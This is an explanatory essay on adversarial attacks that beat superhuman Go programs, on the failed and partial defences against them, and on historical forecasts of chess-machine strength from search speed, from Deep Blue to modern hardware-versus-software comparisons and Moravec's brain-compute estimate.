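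Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, although both are superhuman. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Averaging the evaluations of several such programs would therefore not remove the error.

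Retraining worked better than search against the original adversary. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, which used 32 visits per move. The old network had still lost games with ten million visits. The new network was also larger and had trained for longer, but the adversary's results had declined steadily since the change in training.

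However, the network had learned to handle only particular examples from the class. After Wang and his co-authors trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the same approach to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: KataGo's continued retraining, nine rounds of alternating training between a KataGo network and its adversary, and a different network design, the vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each.

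| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's result rules out the usual network design as the sole cause, since the transformer processes the board differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may seldom see these positions and never learn to judge them properly.

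More search defeated some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but its win rate at 4,096 visits levelled off at 4%. Another exploited a different kind of mistake and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it also did much worse as KataGo searched more. Whether search helps therefore depends on the individual error, even within one network. In some of these attacks, even a search of 65,536 visits did not reach the consequences of the mistake.

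The defences did make attacks require more compute, and Tseng and his co-authors think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, the handicap was worth about 18 points, and KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. Press accounts describe ordinary play, with solid territory and one large fight, unlike the adversary's method. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, but Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently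 with two.

Shin also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A program that learns from playing itself evaluates a trick as if the opponent will answer it correctly, so it gives tricks little value. More search would help it find the correct answer, but not estimate how likely a human is to miss it.

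## Forecasts of chess machines made from search speed

In 1990, two teams that had built chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University published opposite forecasts of what a much faster search would achieve. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues had built Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. They projected that a successor a thousand times faster would be about 500 rating points stronger than the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech, concluded that deeper search would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future unless the machine also had more chess knowledge. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers.

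By then three members of Hsu's team had moved to IBM, where they worked on the successor, Deep Blue. It lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997.

### The forecasts of 1990

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues planned to combine 1,000 custom chips into a machine that would search a billion positions per second. They expected it to look 14 or 15 plies ahead in most lines and 30 to 60 in forcing ones. "If the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds", they wrote, it would have a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. These are US Chess Federation ratings, which at that level were about 100 points higher than those of the international federation, FIDE.

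Two figures in the article are enough to reproduce the forecast. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six and adds about 200 points, so

rating gain = 200 · log₆(new speed / old speed)

Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions per second and played at a rating of just over 2600. A billion positions per second is 1,333 times as many. If each extra ply requires six times as many positions and adds 200 points, that speed gives 4.02 more plies and 803 more points. This is 77 Elo per doubling of speed, less than Newborn's 100. The 200-point figure came from the programs of the 1970s and was consistent with Thompson's self-play matches, which stopped at nine plies. Hsu and colleagues assumed that ratings would keep rising by the same amount per ply well beyond that depth.

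The Deep Thought team was more cautious about the machine's match results than about its predicted rating. They believed the machine would be strong enough to challenge Kasparov seriously "by virtue of its speed alone", and that other planned improvements would let it win, perhaps as soon as 1992. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated an objection by the French commentator Pierre Nolot. Nolot pointed out that a player rated 3400 would win at least 23 of 25 games against Kasparov, and asked why the team wrote only of a challenge. His arithmetic was about right, since a 500-point lead gives an expected score of 23.7 out of 25. Hsu replied that the figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

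Kasparov told the team that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) He expected the best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

Berliner's forecast came from the experiment with Hitech and Lotech. Regan quotes its abstract, which concludes that extending the search without adding knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Berliner also had evidence from Hitech's own results. *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* (Berliner, 1990) reports that Hitech's rating rose from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 on unchanged hardware, as his team taught it to recognise more patterns. By Hsu's rule, gaining those 263 points from speed alone would have required a machine about ten times as fast.

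Hsu replied in the same newsgroup thread that a rating of 2413 was roughly what one would expect from Hitech's speed. This is consistent with Deep Thought's results, since it searched about six times as many positions and was about 200 points stronger. But Hitech had searched just as fast when its rating was 2150. Hsu also estimated that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the university machines would be at the same speed, and he attributed this to "something extra" that both Hitech and Deep Thought lacked.

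Both men accepted that knowledge affects the level of the rating curve, but they disagreed about whether speed could bring a machine with modest knowledge to the top level of play. Hsu thought that "speed alone is enough", although he didn't want it to be the only emphasis. The mathematician Noam Elkies asked in the thread whether the commercial programs would keep their 300-point lead if they ran a thousand times faster. He guessed that it would shrink, but nobody there had data on this.

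Other researchers gave forecasts at a conference panel the next year, recorded in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to defeat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up positions that a computer did not understand at all, even with a thousandfold increase in speed. Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25.

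### What IBM built

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists the speed of each machine in the series. The last column of the table gives the ratings that the 1990 rule predicts from those speeds, starting from Deep Thought's rating of 2600 at 750,000 positions per second. Kasparov's record rating on the same scale was about 2900.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Rating by the 1990 rule |
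|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million | 2590–2710 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 2790–2850 |
| Deep Blue, first match | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 3070–3150 |
| Deep Blue, rematch | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 3150–3220 |
| Machine planned in 1990 | – | 1,000 | 1 billion | 3400 |

The 1997 machine used 30 general-purpose processors to control 480 chess chips. Hsu (1999) describes how the processors and chips divided a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions four plies further, and the chips searched the last four plies and followed captures to a quiet position. The processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the depth, so the complicated rules for extending forcing lines could run in software without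 slowing the machine.

Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so 480 of them could in theory have reached the forecast speed of one billion. But the chips were often idle, and Hsu gives a sustained speed of 200 million. Campbell and his co-authors report a lower average from the match itself, 126 million in searches longer than a minute. They estimate from indirect evidence that the parallel search was about 8% efficient in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. At those rates, the 480 chips were equivalent to 38 to 58 chips running at full efficiency.

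A three-minute search reached 12.2 plies on average, and about 40 along forcing lines. The forecast had assumed 14 or 15 plies. If each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, the lower speed accounts for 0.9 to 1.2 plies of the shortfall. The extensions probably account for much of the rest, since they reduced the full-width search by about two plies in the team's experiments. The team accepted the shallower search because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine in the lines that mattered.

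### Knowledge first, speed second

In the first match Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games and lost the last two. Hsu had originally set out to see what a thousandfold speed-up would do. He concluded, "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." He explained that Kasparov learned during the match, which the machine could hardly do, and that its chess knowledge still had gaps for him to exploit.

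For the rematch, the team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip. "The integration level had to come first; speed would be second", Hsu wrote. The new chip recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400, and the team added many of the new ones to address specific problems in the 1996 games or in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Thought's evaluation function had used only about 120 parameters. Campbell and colleagues spent the vast majority of their time between the matches designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function, and left the parallel search largely as it was.

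One of the features valued rooks on files that might soon open. A rook is normally worth more on a file without pawns, because it can move freely along the file. If the pawn in front of the rook could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the chip gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and his co-authors call this feature critically important in the second game of the rematch, which Deep Blue won.

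Putting the evaluation function in hardware also removed the usual trade-off between knowledge and speed, because the full evaluation took a fixed time however many features applied. But nobody could add a feature once the chips were made. The hardware of Deep Thought 2 could not recognise bishops on squares of opposite colours, which often lead to a draw, and a software patch slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. The team made the weight of every feature adjustable in Deep Blue, and they changed weights between games of the rematch.

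The same priorities led the team to work on chess knowledge instead of further software improvements, which Hsu estimated could have made the system two to four times as fast. By the 1990 rule, that speedup would have added 77 to 155 rating points. The team evidently expected to gain more from the knowledge, at least against Kasparov, but published no measurement of its effect.

Hsu had once valued such knowledge less. In 1991 he told the panel that capable chess experts had changed Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without improving it much, and had sometimes made it worse. He wanted experts to identify the important features, but he wanted statistical methods to set their weights. But for Deep Blue, the team set most of the weights by hand and used automatic tools in only two cases.

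The machine was also about twice as fast in the rematch, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of added knowledge. A better comparison comes from the practice matches played by small versions with 24 chips. Before the first match, one scored 2.5 out of 6 against three grandmasters, and before the rematch, another scored 3 out of 4 against two. The newer chips were only about 25% faster, so if the small version did improve, most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the evaluation function. But ten games against five different opponents are far too few to show that it improved.

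### Levy against Cray Blitz

Hsu's example of a knowledge gap was a four-game match in 1984 between David Levy, an international master, and Cray Blitz. Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer and was one of the strongest programs of its time. By Hsu's account the two were of comparable strength, but Levy exploited typical computer weaknesses and won 4–0. If they had been equal, Levy's chance of winning all four games would have been at most 1 in 16, and lower given the possibility of draws.

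A rating can hide this kind of weakness because it averages over opponents who aren't looking for it. Suppose a program scores 60% in ordinary games but only 5% in games that reach a type of position it evaluates badly. Most opponents reach such positions by chance in 10% of their games, while a prepared opponent reaches them deliberately in 70%. Suppose also that a faster version of the program scores 76% in ordinary games but still only 5% in games that reach those positions.

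| Program | Score against unprepared opponents | Score against a prepared opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 21.5% |
| Faster | 68.9% | 26.3% |

The original program performs about 256 Elo worse against the prepared opponent than against unprepared ones. Speed adds 107 Elo against unprepared opponents but only 46 against the prepared one. In this example, someone who measured the value of speed in ordinary tournaments would overestimate its value in a match against the prepared opponent by a factor of more than two.

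Hsu saw a similar problem in Deep Thought. In his slides for a talk on the Deep Blue chip, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he calls it a tournament grandmaster but not a match grandmaster, because in serious matches human grandmasters learn from a computer's mistakes.

Faster search may close the gap for many weaknesses. In 1989 Levy lost all four games he played against Deep Thought, which searched several times as many positions as Cray Blitz and extended forcing lines further. Levy's approach may no longer have worked, or he may have faced a much stronger opponent. But in 1996 Kasparov still found gaps in a machine about a hundred times faster than Deep Thought.

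### Estimates of Deep Blue's strength

Deep Blue won the rematch against Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, a score that corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo. For six games, Heinz's formula for the margin of error puts Deep Blue's true strength between 253 points below Kasparov's and 658 above. Draws, which the formula ignores, make the real range narrower, but the match alone is weak evidence of the machine's rating.

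The two matches together give a better test of the 1990 rule than either does alone. At the speeds in the table, the rule puts Deep Blue about 210 rating points above Kasparov in 1996 and about 300 above him in 1997. Deep Blue should therefore have scored about 9.7 out of 12. It scored 5.5, which gives a 95% range for its strength from 268 rating points below Kasparov to 182 above. Even after correcting for the lower speed, the rule still seems to have overestimated Deep Blue. However, the calculation treats the 1996 and 1997 machines as one, and a prepared Kasparov may have been a harder opponent for Deep Blue than his rating implies.

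A chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec made to support his estimate of the human brain's computing power also suggests a shortfall. It shows chess machines rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes the rise to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted position scores, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences searched. The gain is 1,900 points over about 23 doublings, or 82 per doubling, close to the 77 of the 1990 rule. But the 82 points include gains from better evaluation and search methods, so the gain from speed alone must have been smaller.

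Regan describes the points in the later part of the chart as lying close to a straight line up to Deep Thought 2, near 2700 at 11 plies. At 200 points per ply, that line reaches 3100 at 13 plies and 3400 at 14.5, as Hsu and colleagues had projected. Moravec plotted Deep Blue at 13 plies with a rating of 2700 to 2750, 350 to 400 points below the line.

Regan also made his own estimate from the quality of the moves. He had the program Rybka 3 analyse every position from the ninth move on, except repetitions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. He then used a statistical model to compare each move played with the alternatives and find the rating at which human players choose equally well. A match provides about 200 moves to analyse but only six results, so this method gets more information from a small number of games.

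| Games | Machine's moves | Kasparov's moves | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 | 2 out of 6 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 | 3.5 out of 6 |

The estimate of 2850 for 1997 is 100 to 150 points higher than Moravec's figure, though his figure is well within the estimate's margin of error. The estimate for the machine that lost in 1996 is 65 points higher than the one for 1997. That difference is much too small to show that the 1996 machine played better, but the estimates show no sign of the improvement the team had worked for.

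Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, although Regan's method rates his moves 305 points below the machine's. The method measures average accuracy, and a player whose moves are less accurate on average can still win a match by leading the opponent into the few positions it handles badly. Regan warns that his ratings measure accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets for the opponent.

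The same table includes seven sets of games that Deep Thought played in 1988 and 1989. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 2756 ± 112 for Deep Thought and 2881 ± 138 for Deep Blue's two matches, a gain of 125 ± 178 points. Under the 1990 rule, the increase in speed alone would have added 500 to 600 points. Regan's method may understate the difference. It measures similarity to Rybka's choices, and he trained it on players rated 1600 to 2700, so any figure above that range is an extrapolation. Still, the upper end of the estimated gain is only about 300 points.

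### Which claims survive

Nobody built the machine in Hsu's forecast, so the figure of 3400 was never tested directly. Deep Blue did test the rule behind it, at roughly an eighth to a fifth of the planned speed. The matches, Moravec's chart and Regan's ratings all put Deep Blue below the rule's prediction. This fits Berliner's complaint that projections of the gain from deeper search had repeatedly been too high.

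Diminishing returns could explain the whole shortfall. Heinz later found that Fritz 6 gained about 100 Elo per ply between 9 and 12 plies, half what Hsu's team had assumed. The speed-up from Deep Thought to the 1997 machine was worth about three plies. Adding 300 points to Deep Thought's 2600 gives 2900, which equals Kasparov's record rating on the same scale. That agrees well with his two close matches against Deep Blue. Fritz was a different program, so the agreement may be partly luck.

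The knowledge gaps that Kasparov exploited could also explain it, and the results don't distinguish between the two causes. Every feature on the chip had an adjustable weight, so the team could have run a more decisive test by setting most of the weights to zero and having the 1997 machine play with an evaluation function about as simple as Deep Thought's. Campbell and his co-authors do not mention such a test.

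The claim that speed alone would make a machine a serious challenger therefore remains unproven. Deep Blue was a serious challenger in 1996, but by then its evaluation function was far richer than Deep Thought's. The broader prediction, that a much faster machine with other improvements would beat the champion, came true five years later than Hsu and colleagues had hoped. Hsu's own view ended up closer to Berliner's. In his slides, he describes search speed as apparently necessary for beating the champion and adds that "Speed alone might not be enough".

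Even the claim that speed was necessary held only for the programs of the time. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament. Regan rates its moves there at 2905 ± 165, about the same as Deep Blue's. The phone had a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power, so better software must have made up the difference.

Berliner's own forecast has not been disproved, mainly because nobody met its condition. He had ruled out a world champion that searched deeper "without increasing the present level of knowledge", and IBM increased both search depth and knowledge. Neither Deep Blue's victory nor the work on its evaluation function therefore shows whether he was right.

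Kasparov had said that a player like himself could prepare for a machine's weaknesses, and he did so in 1996. By the following year, the team had fixed some of the weaknesses he had exploited and could adjust the machine between games. The "long time to come" in Schaeffer's forecast was six years, and Marsland's limit of 25 years was far too cautious, although the match Kasparov lost had six games instead of 12.

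## Forecasting capability from compute when evaluation also improves

A historical trend of playing strength against computing power overstates what computing power alone will add, because programmers were improving evaluation and search in the same years. The slope of 82 Elo per doubling in Moravec's chart of chess machines, for example, includes gains from the work of several generations of programmers. A forecaster who multiplies such a slope by the number of future doublings assumes that programmers will keep making improvements at the same pace.

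A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be when a forecast attributes all rating gains to compute. Suppose that compute doubles every 18 months and that each doubling adds 50 Elo to a program that otherwise stays the same. Better evaluation adds another 30 Elo a year, or 45 in 18 months. A chart of the best program's rating against compute then shows a gain of 95 Elo per doubling. Ten more doublings along this trend would add 950 Elo. If the evaluation function stopped improving and only the hardware got faster, ten doublings would add 500.

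In general,

trend slope = *b* + *g* · *T*

where *b* is the gain per doubling for a fixed program, *g* is the yearly gain from better evaluation, and *T* is the number of years in which compute doubles. The slope therefore changes with the pace of hardware, even if nothing about the programs changes.

| Time for compute to double | Gain from compute | Gain from evaluation in that time | Slope of the trend |
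|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 18 months | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 3 years | 50 | 90 | 140 |

If a company increases its spending so that its compute doubles every six months, ten doublings will add 650 Elo, not the 950 that the old trend predicts. If compute stops growing, the trend underestimates progress, because it predicts none while better evaluation would still add 30 Elo a year.

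If compute doubles on a regular schedule, the ratings in this example fit three explanations equally well: 50 Elo per doubling plus 30 a year, 95 per doubling and nothing a year, or 20 per doubling plus 50 a year. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help tell these apart. A researcher needs data from a period when compute grew unevenly, or has to run the same program at different speeds.

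### Regressions for chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted straight lines to the historical performance of chess and Go programs. For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power in positions searched per second. The ratings come from games against humans until 2006 and from the computer world championship after that. For Go, they collected programs since 1990, measured computing power in floating-point operations per second, and inferred each rating from the human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones.

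| Game | Observations | Elo per tenfold compute (standard error) | Elo per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 (16) | 73 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 (24) | 74 | 49% |

Neither equation has a term for the year or software quality, so the slopes include the effects of whatever improved alongside the hardware. In these data, chess ratings rose by 37.6 Elo a year and computing power by 38% a year, which is a little under half a doubling. If a fixed program had gained 50 Elo per doubling, hardware would account for about 23 of the 37.6 points and better programs for the other 14 or so.

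The 88% measures only how closely the ratings follow a line. Thompson and colleagues read it as the contribution of computing power to progress in chess, which leaves 12% for everything else. In the invented example, however, the ratings would lie exactly on the line, so compute would explain 100% of the variation even though it produced only 500 of the 950 points. Thompson and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they credit "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". With those algorithm changes included, the slope is a fair summary of the past, but it doesn't apply to a program whose evaluation function stays the same.

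The paper also gives two arguments that computing power causes the improvement. Engineers in these fields run experiments, such as letting a weather model compute for two hours instead of the usual one, and owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that *b* is above zero, but they don't establish its size, which for Houdini 3 fell from 303 Elo to 68 as the search grew.

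A supplement to the paper comes closer to separating the causes by comparing the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in compute. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new program appears after a year with four times the compute of its predecessor and gains 130 Elo, and that another appears a year later with no more compute and gains 30. Both gains include the steady 30 points a year, so the other 100 points in the first must come from the two doublings of compute.

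With this method, the slope for Go falls only slightly, from 246 to 209 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or 63 per doubling. For chess it falls from 242 to 93, or 28 per doubling, which reduces the forecast gain from ten doublings from about 730 points to 280. The estimate of 93 is very uncertain, with a 95% range from −15 to 201. The typical error in this regression is 1,767 Elo, half of the highest rating in the data, so a few outliers may dominate it. Thompson and his co-authors add that the test is strict because it counts only gains that arrive with the new hardware, and programmers may need years to use a faster machine well.

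Two of the measures in the main regressions are also flawed. Positions per second depends on software as well as hardware, so a slower but better evaluation function like Stockfish's lowers a program's "computing power" while raising its rating. The second measure, Elo, affects the paper's main conclusion, which is that linear gains in performance need exponential growth in compute, whereas economists usually assume a power law. Elo is logarithmic, and 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 242 points from ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds by four, so the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.6, which is a power law. Grace (2013) warned in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on another.

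### Subtracting the effect of hardware

Grace used a different method in her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She estimated how much a program gains from faster hardware, subtracted this from the total progress, and credited the rest to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Hardware seemed to account for around half of the progress in both games.

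The chess estimate rests on several rough measurements that do not agree well. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that each ply needs six times the speed and adds 200 points. They supported this by showing that the best programs gained 200 points for each ply that hardware added between 1978 and 1989, but this check did not separate the effect of hardware from that of software. Grace objects that their estimate would leave almost no room for gains from better software in those 11 years, which she finds implausible.

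In 2008 the SSDF rating list moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Using another list, Grace estimates that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that a 64-bit system adds about 30. Two doublings of the cores plus the 64-bit system would therefore account for 90 to 150 points. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled processor speed, compared with the 60 that players on computer-chess forums usually assume.

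The same episode shows how easily a forecaster can credit software with gains that came from hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the 2008 jump in the list's top rating as four years of ordinary progress, or about 200 points at 50 Elo a year, and as the most notable break in the series between 1984 and 2018. But the new machines arrived together with a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, and could account for more than half of the jump. Lists that kept the same hardware also jumped around that time, so the program did improve a great deal.

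For Go, Grace reproduces measurements that Dailey made in 2008 with MoGo and a much weaker program called FatMan. The two were about equally strong when MoGo ran 64 playouts per move and FatMan ran 1,024. From there, each doubling of playouts added around 100 Elo, with diminishing returns for both. In this range, FatMan needed 16 times as many playouts to match MoGo, but gained about as much from each further doubling.

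Grace treats her figures as first impressions. Researchers tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about. Her estimate that hardware accounted for half of the progress also reflects how fast hardware and software improved in the past. If each added 25 Elo a year and compute doubled every 18 months, playing strength would rise 75 Elo per doubling, twice what a frozen program would gain.

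### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software by running programs on hardware from another period. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov when running a modern chess program. A hardware overhang exists when there is enough computing power but the available algorithms use it badly. Hippke played about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and some older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, the speed of a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor. Hippke concluded that better algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

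The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced the MIPS estimates with measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors. It estimates that Stockfish on a 1997 PC would have matched Kasparov's level, which at the time took a supercomputer. Ordinary PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so the software was worth about ten years of hardware. The 1997 date is doubtful because the post's own rating ladder implies an earlier one. On that ladder, Stockfish needs about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850. In a game of 40 moves in 15 minutes, that is 3,700 nodes per second, and a 1995 Pentium already managed 6,200. Hippke acknowledges that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

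Other errors could make the overhang estimate too low or too high. The ladder starts from Stockfish's rating against many programs, then subtracts the differences between faster and slower copies in self-play. If self-play exaggerates these differences, the slowed-down Stockfish was stronger than 2850 and the overhang is larger. But the test also gave it more memory than old machines had, which would make the overhang look too large. Slow hardware also weakened neural networks more. On an ordinary processor, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. All these comparisons change both the search and the evaluation function, so they measure the value of software as a whole.

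Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that one such test cannot be enough. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the third part, he proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. The first measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old program running on old hardware. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up with the new program running on new hardware.

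The two answers can be very different. In an invented example, an old program is rated 2400 on old hardware and gains 50 Elo per doubling, while a new program starts at 2500 and gains 70. The new hardware is 12 doublings faster.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 3000 |
| New program | 2500 | 3340 |

On old hardware, the new program matches the old one with 1.4 fewer doublings, or 2.7 times less compute. On new hardware, the old program needs 6.8 more doublings, or about 110 times the compute, to match the new one. Both figures correctly measure the same software progress. The split of the 940 points between hardware and software also depends on which is upgraded first. Hardware adds 600 points if it comes first and 840 if it comes second, because 240 points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine.

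If a weak evaluator flattens the old program's rating curve, as in this example, a forecaster who measures software progress on old hardware will miss most of its value on new hardware. If the weaker program has the steeper curve, as Lotech may have had, the forecaster will overestimate that value.

Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first played a current Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This puts its lead above roughly 1,130 Elo but gives no upper limit, and Hippke estimated that a proper measurement would take days of computing.

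One match compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, which uses a neural evaluation. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those years, which raised Stockfish 3's strength by 189 Elo. The gap between the two versions is 379 Elo on a rating list that includes many different programs and 631 Elo in the developers' self-play tests. Dividing 189 by these gaps, Hippke attributed 30–50% of the progress to compute.

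This division probably credits compute with too much of the progress. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they contain only the gain from software, and the total progress is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. Compute's share is then 33% with the first gap and 23% with the second. Measured in doublings, its share is 38%, since hardware supplied three and software was worth five. The measurements also do not fit each other well. If five doublings close the gap and returns diminish, the first three should close at least 60% of it, but they closed half or less. Hippke used games of 30 seconds or less and may have mixed self-play ratings with ratings from the list.

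| Source | Period | Method | Compute's share of progress in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Fit ratings to positions per second | 88% of the variation |
| Grace | Four decades to 2013 | Subtract the effect of hardware | About half |
| *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 2013–2021 | Run an old version at higher speeds | 30–50%, or 23–38% recalculated |

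The share falls as the methods better separate software from hardware. Part of the difference may be real, because the last row covers years when programs already searched deeply and another doubling added little.

Commenters under Christiano's post raised two objections to using such results for AI in general. One is that chess has improved in small, steady steps over a long time, while in other fields a single idea has turned an impossible task into an easy one. The other is that a modern Go neural network, running on one processor core with a single playout per move, plays at a high amateur rank that old programs could not reach on large clusters. But training that network takes a great deal of modern computing. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that the old machines could not have produced, or at least to measure its effect. Without this rule, compute used in training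 counts as a software improvement.

### Deep Blue as a measure of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used a chess machine to support a forecast about AI as a whole. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He expected machines of that power to become cheap in the 2020s.

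Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of this estimate of the brain's power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. If so, the two players had about equal power for the game, and their nearly equal results support the estimate.

Moravec's argument assumes that equal playing strength implies equal computing power, but a program with a better evaluator needs less search to reach the same strength. In Hippke's test, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating with 68 MIPS. Multiplying that by thirty, as Moravec did for Deep Blue, gives about 2,000 MIPS for the whole brain, twice his figure for the retina alone. This estimate is implausibly low, yet it comes from applying the same reasoning to a different program. The assumption that chess uses one-thirtieth of the brain's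 computing power also has no independent support. If the fraction were one-thousandth, Deep Blue would imply a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

Commentators also disputed the retina estimate. In a published commentary on the article, Anders Sandberg preferred to compare the brain and the retina by number of neurons instead of size. This makes the brain equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, or 1 to 10 million MIPS. His other method, based on signals between groups of brain cells, gave 10 billion MIPS.

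Even a correct estimate of the compute required could only be used to predict when the hardware will be sufficient. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, noted that Moravec's examples (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting) were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited them. These researchers chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows. If they were right, progress on those problems need not follow the speed of computers. Another commentator argued that reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for less than $6,000, in which case human-level AI was already "'merely' a small matter of programming".

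Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but argued that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress.

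He then sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Affordable machines reach that level in year 20. If the researchers' employer dismissed all but ten of them and spent the savings on hardware, the machines would reach it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model therefore needed an equation for how many successful trials a given number of researchers and machines produce.

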